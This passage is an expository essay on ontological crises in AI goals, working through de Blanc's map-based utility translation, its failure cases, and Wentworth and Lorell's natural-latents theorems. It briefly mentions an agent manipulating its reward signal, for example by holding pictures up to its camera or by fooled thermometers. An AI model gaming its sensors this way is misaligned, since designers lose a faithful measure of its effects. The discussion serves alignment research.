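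To measure how close a map is to an isomorphism, he starts from bisimulation, an idea from computer science. In decision processes with rewards, bisimulation treats two states as equivalent if they give the same immediate reward and have the same chances of leading to equivalent next states, as *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) explains. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that merging the states of a world model by a structure-preserving map is equivalent to a bisimulation.

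In de Blanc's version, each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what action *x* will do in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model with *φ*, apply *x* there, and translate the result back with a second map, which he calls *φ*⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The matrix product *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ* applies these steps from right to left, and it should be close to *T*₁ˣ. The old model should also predict roughly the same sensor readings for a translated state as the new model does for the original, so *A*₀*φ* should be close to *A*₁. Both conditions should also hold with the models exchanged.

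He measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution with an approximation. It is the extra surprise, on average, for someone who trusts the approximation while events follow the true distribution. The divergence is zero if the two agree, and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. For a true distribution *P* and an approximation *Q*,

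*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)).

If an event is certain and the approximation gives it a probability of 0.355, the divergence is −ln 0.355, or about 1.04. For two matrices, *D* is the sum of the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses *φ* and *φ*⁻¹ together to minimize

Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹).

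The formula printed in the paper has *φ*⁻¹*A*₀*φ* and *φA*₁*φ*⁻¹ in the last two terms. In general these products are undefined, because *A*₀*φ* has a row for each sensor symbol and *φ*⁻¹ has a column for each old state. The version above follows the paper's prose, where *A*₀*φ* should be close to *A*₁ and *A*₁*φ*⁻¹ should be close to *A*₀.

A reader in the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which changes if *P* and *Q* are swapped. The criterion as a whole doesn't favor either model, since swapping *O*₀ with *O*₁ and *φ* with *φ*⁻¹ leaves the total the same. But the paper gives no argument for the choice, and the divergence causes problems when the new model allows an observation that the old one ruled out. Another reader thought that specific algorithms were premature while so many philosophical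 problems remained open.

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the criterion on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* = (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. He thought stopping one step short was just about defensible, because the corridor is longer than expected, and that any other answer would be odd.

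He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this *φ*:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
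| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated utility is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor.

The middle place has no good counterpart in the old model, and the criterion penalizes mapping it to any single old place. If *φ* sent it entirely to old place 2, a move to the left would lead to old place 1, which the published *φ*⁻¹ translates as new place 1. The agent would actually arrive at new place 2. The translation would assign that result a probability of zero, making the divergence infinite. Dividing the middle place between two old places raises the probability to 0.355.

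De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the result for the middle place, because four states can't distinguish all five places. After an agent that starts in the middle translates its position both ways, its probability of being there is only 0.276, lower than its probability of being in either neighboring place.

The right end is an easy target because it has its own sensor symbol. The terms that compare sensor predictions match the right end of one corridor to the right end of the other, however many places lie between the ends.

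### A value nobody chose

A goal that the paper doesn't consider is to stand second from the right. In the old model, *U* = (0, 0, 1, 0). Applying the published *φ* gives

*Uφ* = (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0).

New place 4, second from the right, is worth 1. The middle place is worth almost half a point, although it is third from the right and the designers never assigned half a point to anything.

This half point changes what the agent does. The agent can stand still only by pushing against an end wall, so anywhere else it has to move back and forth. If only place 4 counted, alternating between places 3 and 4 would average 0.5 per step, the same as alternating between places 4 and 5. Under the translated utility, places 3 and 4 average 0.748 while places 4 and 5 still average 0.5, so the agent always chooses the middle of the corridor over the end.

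The agent may know that it is in the middle of a five-place corridor. Averaging would make sense if it were instead unsure which of two old places it was in. 0.496 reflects how useful old place 3 is for predicting moves from the middle, but the utility function uses it as a degree of success.

Some goals avoid the problem. "Stay away from both ends" is (0, 1, 1, 0) in the old model and becomes (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0), which is right apart from rounding. A goal transfers cleanly if, whenever *φ* splits a new state among several old states, the goal gives those old states equal value. Designers could check for this and decide the remaining cases themselves, if they were still around when the agent changed its model.

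### Opposite goals with the same score

The criterion can also fail to choose between two maps that reverse a goal. De Blanc doesn't discuss such a case, but a very small one is easy to construct. Suppose the old model has two states, *a* and *b*, and the new model has two states, *c* and *d*. All four produce the same sensor symbol, and every action swaps the two states of a model. Write *I* for the map that sends *c* to *a* and *d* to *b*, and *X* for the map that sends *c* to *b* and *d* to *a*. As matrices,

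*I* = (1 0; 0 1), *X* = (0 1; 1 0), *T*₀ = *T*₁ = *X*, *A*₀ = *A*₁ = (1 1).

The old model's prediction for the new one is *IXI* = *X* when *φ* = *φ*⁻¹ = *I*, and *XXX* = *X* when *φ* = *φ*⁻¹ = *X*. Both predictions equal *T*₁, and the sensor predictions are (1 1) in both cases. The calculation in the other direction is identical, so both pairs of maps score 0, the lowest possible score.

If the designers wanted state *a*, then *U* = (1, 0). The map *I* translates this as (1, 0), so the agent wants *c*. The map *X* translates it as (0, 1), so the agent wants *d*. A hill-climbing search can arrive at either map, depending on where it starts. Adding an action that leaves the state unchanged doesn't distinguish the two maps, because *XIX* = *I*. With the wrong map, the agent could use that action to keep the world in the state its designers wanted to avoid.

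A different measure of distance would not help choose between the two maps, since both are perfect isomorphisms and meet all three of de Blanc's conditions. The agent's history might help. If the agent was confident that it was in *a* under the old model and in *c* under the new one, that would be a reason to pair *a* with *c*. The criterion leaves this evidence out because it uses transition and output probabilities but no beliefs about the current state. Putnam's account of "water" relied on this kind of evidence, since Oscar's samples connected the word to one liquid and not its double.

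Exact ties should be rare in a detailed model, where most states differ in some observable way. Near ties are more worrying, because a tiny difference in predictive accuracy could decide which of two opposite goals the agent pursues.

### Observations the old model ruled out

Suppose the agent's sensor can register a green flash, but the old model gives the flash a probability of zero in every state. Row *k* of *A*₀, the row for the flash, then contains only zeros. For any map *φ* and any new state *s*,

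(*A*₀*φ*)(*k*, *s*) = Σ *A*₀(*k*, *r*) *φ*(*r* | *s*) = 0.

If the new model gives the flash a positive probability *p* in some state but the old model ruled it out, the divergence *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) includes the term *p* log(*p*/0), which is infinite. No other term can compensate, because the divergence of a column is never negative. Every map therefore has an infinite score, so the criterion can't rank them. The same happens in reverse if the old model allowed an observation that the new one rules out.

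This limit also follows from the criterion, though the paper doesn't mention it. It is serious because seeing something that a model ruled out is about the best reason an agent could have for replacing the model.

One remedy is to give the flash a small probability ε in every old state. *A*₀*φ* then contains ε for every map *φ*, so the flash adds the same penalty to each map and only the other terms affect their ranking. But this works only if ε is the same in every old state. Suppose the flash has a probability of one in a thousand in one old state and one in a million in another. If a new state always produces the flash, mapping it to the first old state instead of the second improves the score by ln 1000, or about 6.9, which is roughly the total score of the published corridor maps. Arbitrary guesses about events that were impossible in the old model could therefore outweigh everything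 else the agent knows.

Another remedy is to use Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into another. Tao, Xu and You (2025) use it in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* to compare states of two decision processes, and it is always finite in their finite models. Their metric combines the difference in immediate reward between two states with the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over next states, for whichever action makes the sum largest. They prove that the maximum rewards an agent can expect from the two states differ by at most the value of this metric.

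However, the metric of Tao and colleagues requires a reward function for both models, and de Blanc's agent lacks one for the new model. Without rewards, every distance would be zero, because nothing else would distinguish the states. Comparing sensor outputs instead might give a version of the criterion that the green flash could not break, but it would still not distinguish *a* from *b*.

### A finer corridor or a longer one

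Whether the translated goal is right can depend on what kind of discovery the agent made. In the University of Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that people have treated several problems as one. In a change of granularity, a model describes the same surroundings in more or less detail, as when it replaces water molecules with hydrogen and oxygen atoms. In a change of context, the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings become larger, smaller or socially different.

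The corridor could be an example of either kind. The agent may have found that the same stretch of floor divides into five places instead of four. The middle fifth then overlaps old places 2 and 3 equally, and the published 0.503 and 0.496 are about right. Or the agent may have found one more place beyond what it had taken for the right-hand wall. New place 3 is then old place 3, and the spot where the designers wanted the agent to stand is new place 4. The matrices are the same in both cases, so the criterion returns the same map whether the corridor is more finely divided or longer.

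Pärnpuu varies the example with a four-by-four grid in which the agent can move only left and right. One row turns out to have a fifth square, but the agent is in another row. It can reach the right end of its own row but not the square farthest to the right in the grid, and the original goal doesn't specify which of these squares is the target.

Pärnpuu says that even changes of granularity vary in difficulty. The easiest are those with a bridge law, a statement that identifies something in one theory with something in another, such as heat with the motion of molecules. The thesis argues that bridge laws fail when one category has many different physical forms, as pain does in humans and chimpanzees. This seems too pessimistic for goals, because *φ* only has to map the new model to the old one. It can map any number of brain states to the single old state "pain", though finding those brain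 states may be hard.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example of a many-to-one translation that works well. A robot hand and a button each occupy one square of a two-by-two grid, which gives 16 arrangements. A person who doesn't care about orientation needs to distinguish only three: the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally opposite. If the person values pressing the button when the hand is on it, this value carries over to all four arrangements in which the hand and button share a square. Lang and Forré call a linear map from a model's features to the person's features a linear ontology translation. They can check it against sequences of events that both sets of features describe, whereas de Blanc's agent has no such shared record.

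The hardest cases for Pärnpuu are pairs of theories whose concepts have no logical relation to each other, as the philosopher Paul Feyerabend said of Newton's and Einstein's physics. Such theories can still account for many of the same observations. Because the criterion compares only behavior and observations, it would return a map between finite versions of the two theories, as long as neither ruled out an observation that the other allowed. That map could predict observations well but lose whatever the designers cared about.

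### What the old model could not distinguish

If *φ* maps two new states to the same distribution over old ones, *U*∘*φ* assigns them the same utility. The translated goal therefore does not depend on any distinction that *φ* drops. For example, *φ* would probably map a carbon-14 diamond and an ordinary one to the same state in the old model, so they would have equal utility.

The same thing would happen with Twin Earth liquids. A brewer's model in 1750 has a state in which the tank is full of water. A later model distinguishes a tank of H2O from a tank of XYZ, but both behave much like the old state, so *φ* should map both to it, and the agent would accept either. On Putnam's view, only H2O fulfills the goal on Earth. De Blanc's method preserves the role a thing played in the old model, which does not always match what the designers' words referred to.

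The method can translate goals about things that don't exist. Eighteenth-century chemists thought a candle in a sealed jar went out when the air was full of phlogiston. If their model had a state for such air, *φ* would plausibly match it with air low in oxygen, since candles go out in both. The goal of clearing a room of phlogiston would then become the goal of letting in fresh air.

Colthurst (2013) objects that *U*∘*φ* "type-checks" (it takes the right inputs and returns numbers) but probably isn't what the agent wants. Suppose an agent assigns values from 0 to 9 to ten positions along a line, then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones. The translated utility rises in steps, so moving from position 30 to 39 gains nothing, while moving from 39 to 40 gains a whole point. A smooth slope, with position *x* worth *x*/10, seems closer to the original aim. A commenter replied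 that *φ* returns probabilities, which can shift gradually from one old state to the next. This is true, but the criterion selects those probabilities for accurate prediction, which doesn't guarantee a sensible slope.

Colthurst would instead require the new utility function's average over each group of ten to equal the old value, then choose among the functions that meet this requirement by general preferences for smoothness, symmetry and simplicity. Designers would have to justify those preferences separately. He also doubts that the agent should have to construct *φ*, because evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities.

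*U*∘*φ* assigns every new state a value that is an average of old utilities, so the value always lies between the lowest and highest of them. If the fifth place in the corridor turned out to be a furnace, the agent would have to rate it, and could not rate it worse than the worst place it already knew.

*Technical model refinement formalism*, an Alignment Forum post, avoids this by using a map *q* that may cover only some of the new environments. Where *q* applies, the new reward is the old reward of the matching environment. Elsewhere, the reward must be extended, and if there isn't exactly one natural way to extend it, it has "splintered". In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum, from whether a car is still a car after someone paints it a new color to extreme ontology changes for which it is unclear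 what to do.

Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, suggests measuring the severity of a change by the smallest total adjustment to the two models' probabilities that would make them consistent, given a relation that pairs old worlds with new ones. This measure doesn't reflect how differently the models conceive of the world. It also doesn't identify the right pairing. If *a* and *b* each have a probability of one half in one model, and *c* and *d* each have a probability of one half in the other, the measure is zero whether *c* is paired with *a* or with *b*. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a post by a category theorist, finds that the formalism doesn't settle which relations between models should count, which is close to the question de Blanc's criterion was meant to answer.

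### Goals about percepts

An agent could avoid translation if its goal referred only to percepts, the inputs it receives from its sensors. New theories don't change which sequences of percepts are possible inputs. AIXI works this way, since it maximizes the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. In the corridor, the goal "see the right-end symbol" would mean the same thing before and after the discovery.

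A utility function that uses both percepts and actions can even express a goal that *φ* blurred. For example, the agent could score a point whenever it has just moved left from a place where it saw the right-end symbol. In a corridor of four, five or fifty places, it would then score only when it is second from the right, with no half points for the middle.

De Blanc rejects this approach because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal, as the diamond agent could by holding pictures up to its camera. If the agent's utility depends on states of a model instead, holding up a picture of a diamond doesn't raise its utility as long as the model represents the picture as a picture.

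His own method still depends heavily on percepts. The sensor terms help determine which old state's value each new state inherits, although percepts don't define the goal. He notes that the method doesn't yet cover agents whose sensors or motors are replaced, or models that are continuous or use time steps of different lengths.

### Translating in advance

De Blanc suggests that the agent might start with probabilities for many ontologies instead of waiting for a discovery. The programmer specifies these ontologies as a parametric family, a set of models that differ only in the values of some adjustable numbers, and writes a utility function for one member that people understand. A procedure then translates that function to all the others before anyone turns the agent on. The agent can compare actions by averaging over the models it considers possible, and it already has a goal for whichever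 one the evidence supports.

The family could consist of corridors with any number of places. Nobody would need to foresee that the real corridor has 37. "Right end" should transfer to every corridor in the family because of the sensor symbol, but "second from the right" would transfer less well. In a corridor of a thousand places, 998 lie between the ends, and the four-place model has only two states for all of them, so their values would depend entirely on how *φ* divided them.

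This approach can supply a goal for worlds of a general kind that the designers foresaw, even if they didn't foresee the details. It doesn't cover worlds outside that family, which was the problem with the diamond agent's classical hypotheses. In *Ontology identification*, that agent knows how to convert the simulated photons in each hypothetical universe into camera data, so all its hypotheses share a sensor format. Designers could translate a goal to every one of these hypotheses and still have no goal for a world with quantum physics.

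The programmer could choose a much larger family, such as all finite state models with the agent's motor and sensor symbols. This family would cover many worlds that nobody had imagined, including corridors that branch or loop. It would also include models that allow observations the original ruled out, and models with several equally good translations. For these last two kinds of model, the criterion would return no utility function or several conflicting ones. Advance translation would therefore give the agent the "complete utility function" De Blanc describes only if the programmer added a rule for those models before turning the agent on.

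## When translation between world models is guaranteed

De Blanc's criterion selects the best available map between two models, and it returns one even when opposite maps score equally well. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead ask what conditions a variable in one model must meet for every rival model of the same observations to contain it in some form. Designers who wrote a goal using only such variables wouldn't need to know which of those models the agent would adopt next.

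Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. An observation can be very large, such as a year of readings from one end of a room. Each model also has a latent variable, which the agent infers rather than observes. Alice's is Λ and Bob's is Ω, and they may have nothing obvious in common. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each agent's latent fully explains why the two observations are related. They then ask when Alice can be sure that Λ is a function of Ω, whichever Ω Bob uses.

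### Mediation and redundancy

A latent mediates between two observations if they are independent of each other once its value is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

If a die may be loaded, a run of sixes makes further sixes more likely, because it suggests that the die favors six. But someone who already knows exactly how the die is loaded learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones, so the die's bias mediates between the rolls.

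A latent is redundant if either observation alone is enough to work it out:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

If a photograph of a bicycle is cut into small patches, the bicycle's color is redundant as long as any single patch is enough to reveal it. The color probably doesn't mediate between patches, since two patches can also share lighting or the line of a tube that runs through both.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If two chunks of the gas are far apart and each holds a great many molecules, either one alone gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about the details of the other beyond the temperature they share. Temperature is therefore also a mediator, at least approximately.

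### Why translation works for natural latents

Suppose that Bob's Ω mediates and Alice's Λ is redundant, and fix Ω at some value ω. The two observations are now independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent as well. But both of them equal Λ, so they always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither one varies. (If each could still be red or blue with equal probability, they would disagree half the time.) So Λ has just one possible value when Ω = ω. Call it *f*(ω). Doing this for every ω gives

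Λ = *f*(Ω).

The converse also holds. Suppose Λ is a function of every mediator that Bob could use. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, because *X*₁ can't vary once it is known, so *X*₂ can't help predict it. Λ must therefore be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument, Λ must be a function of *X*₂, which makes it redundant. Λ is also a mediator by assumption, so it is a natural latent. Under the two assumptions, then, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

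The proof that *f* exists requires only that the old variable, Λ, is redundant and that the new one mediates. The theorem also assumes that Λ mediates, but only to keep Λ from being trivial. A constant, for example, is redundant and is a function of any variable, but it contains no information. A goal defined on a redundant variable is therefore guaranteed a translation even if the variable explains only part of what the observations share. This matters a good deal when there is noise.

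### Two thousand coin flips

Real variables are seldom perfectly redundant, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits of entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin toss has one bit. If the new variable Ω has mediation error ε₁ and the old variable Λ has redundancy error ε₂, someone who knows Ω has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ.

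In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. Beforehand, she treats every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bias corresponds to Ω and mediates exactly between the two batches. The more common side in the first batch corresponds to Λ. The first batch determines Λ completely, and the second usually does, because the same side is usually more common in both.

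The remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, which is consistent with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves substantial doubt only when the bias is that close to one half. This happens in about 6% of cases, with about one bit of doubt in each. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about the winner, given the bias, to about 0.12 bits, or 0.058 if we account for the first batch having no error. Calculating this uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

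These are averages over the coins Carol expects to meet, but an agent pursuing a goal affects which coins it meets. If its other aims led it to use only nearly fair coins, it would face nearly one bit of uncertainty almost every time, and the average from Carol's model would understate that uncertainty.

### From classical to quantum temperature

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* links the mathematics to goals through a claim about human values: their inputs are latent variables in people's world models, as opposed to low-level states of the universe. If *U* assigns a score to each value of a redundant Λ, the agent can score states of its new model by

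*U*(*f*(Ω)).

This has the form of de Blanc's translated utility, except that *f* returns one old value while *φ* returned a probability distribution. The exact case has none of the half points that led the corridor agent to move to the middle.

Suppose de Blanc's classical agent has to keep a sealed tank of gas between 19 and 21 °C, and its goal scores 1 within that range and 0 otherwise. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are long series of readings from the two ends of the tank, and Λ is the temperature. In the classical model, Λ reflects the average energy of particles with exact positions and speeds. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which molecules occupy discrete quantum states without exact positions and speeds.

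If the two models predict the same readings, and the quantum variables explain everything the two ends have in common, then some *f* recovers the temperature from those variables. In this case textbook physics supplies it. For a thin gas in equilibrium,

*T* = Δ / ln(*n*₁/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the average numbers of molecules in a lower and a higher quantum state, and Δ is the energy gap between the states, expressed in kelvins. If Δ is 203.2 and the lower state holds twice as many molecules, *T* is 203.2/0.6931, or about 293.2 kelvins. That is 20 °C, so the goal scores 1. Whoever wrote the goal needed no idea of a quantum state.

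The guarantee covers only situations to which the shared predictions give some probability. If a heater holds one end of the tank at 30 °C and the other at 10 °C, the two ends no longer yield the same temperature, and the old goal was already unclear. In certain crystals, physicists can put more atomic nuclei into the higher-energy state than the lower one. With twice as many in the higher state, the formula returns −293.2 kelvins. Under a goal of staying below 21 °C, this would count as a success, although such nuclei give up heat to anything at an ordinary temperature and are, in that sense, hotter than all of it. The theorem doesn't support that score because the classical model had no such states, so an agent that relied on the formula there would be extending its goal in a way nobody had chosen.

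### Readings or gas

A redundant variable can be calculated from the observations, so a goal defined on it is close to the goals about percepts that de Blanc rejected. Suppose someone warms both thermometers with a match while the gas stays cold, so that the two series of readings agree on the wrong temperature. The quantum model can represent this situation, but two candidates for *f* now give different values, one for the temperature of the gas and one for what the thermometers register. They never differed in the situations that both models predicted, so the theorem doesn't help us choose between them.

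Wentworth and Lorell's own example avoids this, because their observations are the detailed states of chunks of gas, not instrument readings. Both agents then have to describe those states in the same terms, but a classical agent describes them by positions and speeds, a description that isn't available in the quantum model. So designers can choose instrument readings, which survive the change of physics but which someone can fake, or the gas states themselves, which the new physics may not contain. I don't think the theorem offers a way around this. As a compromise, designers could use many different kinds of instruments, which would be harder to fool together.

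### When the new model predicts something else

Agents usually change models because the new one predicts better, and therefore differently. The theorem still applies despite some differences, as long as Alice and Bob agree about *X*₁ and *X*₂. For example, classical and quantum physics can make the same predictions about a tank at room temperature but very different ones about the light from a furnace.

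Approximate agreement about *X*₁ and *X*₂ does not guarantee translation. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, but Bob's is empty because he thinks there is no relationship to explain. Both latents are natural to a very close approximation, but no function can recover Alice's from Bob's.

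A commenter replied that this is as it should be, since Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and one decisive experiment can overturn a field's concepts with very few bits of evidence. That seems right as a defense of natural latents, but it is a problem for goals, because an experiment like that is exactly when an agent would need its old goal translated. The post does construct one latent whose mismatch between two agents stays limited when their predictions are close, but the limit loosens as the number of observations grows.

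### Dividing the observations

Alice and Bob must also split what they observe in the same way, and the choice of split affects the result. The bias of a die is a poor natural latent over 1,000 separate rolls, because the proven bound on the error grows with the number of observations. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as the other, which should give a much tighter bound.

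They usually picture the two observations as separated in space or time. Like the terms of a scrutability base, this division has to make sense in the new ontology. If the new physics has no regions at its basic level, "the left end of the tank" has to be translated before the temperature can be. Dividing observations by sensor would avoid that, but it would mean going back to readings.

Most concepts are shared by some parts of the world and not others, so two observations are also too few for them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* compares with Wentworth and Lorell's, assigns a separate latent to each subset of the observations. In the summary's example, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. The good model has variables for the center of each cluster, the center of each group, and the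 shape that all the clusters share. If Alice and Bob both have perfect models of this kind, Alice's variable for a subset is a function of Bob's variables for that subset and every larger subset containing it. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation still requires both agents to accept the same list of observations at the start.

### How much noise the guarantee can stand

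Exact natural latents almost never exist. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* gives a simple example. Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, so the bit is an exact natural latent. Now suppose that 1% of the time, an independent random bit replaces Bob's copy. The observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant can now be determined with certainty by both agents from their own observations.

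*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how small the error of an approximate natural latent can be for pairs of quantities with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ. The error is how much one observation reveals about the latent once the other is known. If the latent explains the correlation completely, this error is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for one of the observations. This minimum rises toward half a bit as the two quantities become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Similarly, the bias of a loaded die explains everything that two long runs of rolls have in common, but adding the second run halves the variance of an estimate from the first, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are. Letting the latent leave some of the correlation unexplained allows smaller errors, but for nearly identical quantities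 the larger of the two errors can't go below about 0.21 bits.

This is probably a problem for finding concepts that two minds share in full, but translating a goal requires less. The old variable has to be redundant, and only the new model has to explain the correlation between the parts of the system. "The gas is above 19 °C" leaves most of the correlation between the ends of a tank unexplained, but either end is enough to tell whether it is true, except when the gas is very close to 19 °C. The winner of Carol's first batch was a variable of this kind, with an error of 0.058 bits. Coarse goals should therefore translate better than fine ones, and problems should occur mostly at the thresholds.

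Latents can also contain noise. A natural latent with an irrelevant random number attached can still satisfy a slightly weaker version of the conditions, which requires only that neither observation reveal more about the latent than the other does. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved that whenever such a noisy latent exists for two finite observations, a noise-free one also exists whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. A computer has checked the proof. Contributors have since cut the factor to 96 and proved that it can't be lower than 1.948. At 96, a noisy latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a noise-free one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. For a yes-or-no goal, where complete ignorance is one bit, that guarantee is nearly useless, so the practical value of the result depends on how much further the factor can be reduced.

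### Finding the function

The theorem establishes that *f* exists but doesn't show how to find it. Because the temperature is redundant, an agent that has kept *f*₁, the old procedure for calculating it from one end's readings, can estimate *f*. It can run its new model many times, apply *f*₁ to the simulated readings, and record which values of Ω go with which temperatures. With enough runs, that record approximates *f* for common states. This method doesn't work for De Blanc's two-state models, in which opposite maps tied, because all their states produce the same sensor symbol. The agent can't tell from any observation whether the model is in *a* or *b*, so the goal of being in *a* isn't defined on a redundant variable and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can be translated.

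The method requires the agent to recognize the readings and the relevant variables inside its new model, which is Arbital's problem of unknown representation. Wentworth and Lorell grant that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents. The theorem also does not limit how complicated *f* can be. Bob's model could store the temperature in encrypted form and still determine Λ, as the theorem requires, but Alice might be unable to extract the temperature in any reasonable time. The goal would then have a value in the new model that no available procedure could find.

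### Which human goals qualify

*A visual guide to natural latents* contrasts plant species with Victorian politeness. In a mixed field of tulips and sunflowers, tall plants tend to be yellow and short ones red. Species explains this correlation, and either height or color is enough to identify the species. Someone who knew no botany would soon notice the two species, but a few examples of Victorian politeness wouldn't convey the concept to anyone who lacked the background. The guide adds that species is natural only relative to these data, and that the best model would change if someone painted every tulip blue.

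Goals about materials and bulk quantities meet this standard fairly well. You can tell from either half of a gemstone that it is diamond, and two gauges can each show that a tank is full. The number of diamonds in the universe is not redundant, because you can't determine it from any single region. An agent could perhaps translate "diamond" region by region and add up the results, but the theorem doesn't cover this, and small errors could accumulate.

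"Water" qualifies, but the variable supported by observations in 1750 is not the one Putnam had in mind. With the tests available then, samples from a lake and from the rain above it would each show a clear liquid that boils at a certain temperature. No test would separate H2O from XYZ, so the variable that the brewer's observations support covers both liquids, as de Blanc's translated goal did. A modern laboratory's observations support a finer variable, because each sample shows the same hidden kind, much as Putnam's "same liquid" requires.

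Goals about people look harder. Someone in pain may hide it, so their face and words aren't reliable evidence. Consent depends on what people said beforehand and what they understood, and a short stretch of behavior may show neither. Longer or richer observations would help with both. Wentworth and Lorell have a reason for optimism about ordinary words. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings before hearing the words. This suggests many everyday concepts are natural in something like the technical sense, at least for human minds.

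### Do separately trained networks converge?

If many different learners form similar internal concepts, goals defined in terms of those concepts are more likely to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell cite work on neural networks as evidence for this, particularly *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola. Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they tested whether different models place the same pairs of data points close together. One common score lists each item's nearest neighbors in two networks and counts how many appear on both lists.

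The strongest theoretical support is a 2025 proof, which Ziyin and Chuang explain, about deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers only multiply and add. Training by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of many small corrections, brings two of these networks to the same representation up to a rotation, even if they differ in width, depth and training data. This is surprising because most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property. The proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can fail, and networks in practical use are not linear.

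Later experiments differ on how much models' representations converge. Gröger and colleagues (2026) retested the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their work to suggest that part of the apparent agreement may be spurious, because chance correlations are more likely in larger models. According to *The Platonic Brain* (2026), agreement about overall geometry largely disappears, while agreement about nearest neighbors persists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is more favorable to the hypothesis. Across image and language models, it finds that agreement about how items relate, both on the large scale and among near neighbors, survives a correction for chance and generally increases with the models' capacity. Agreement weakens substantially as the tests require a closer match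 in actual distances.

The most skeptical results come from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. It used centered kernel alignment, a score that reaches 1 when two networks have the same pattern of similarities among their inputs. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made them less alike. The similarity was concentrated in the layers that process input, before the models reach a decision, and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data. The comparison with untrained networks doesn't quite establish this, because training may remove similarities that came from the architecture and add others that come from the world, and one overall score can't separate the two effects. The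 comparison does show that, without a baseline, a score of 0.6 can't be taken as a sign of shared concepts.

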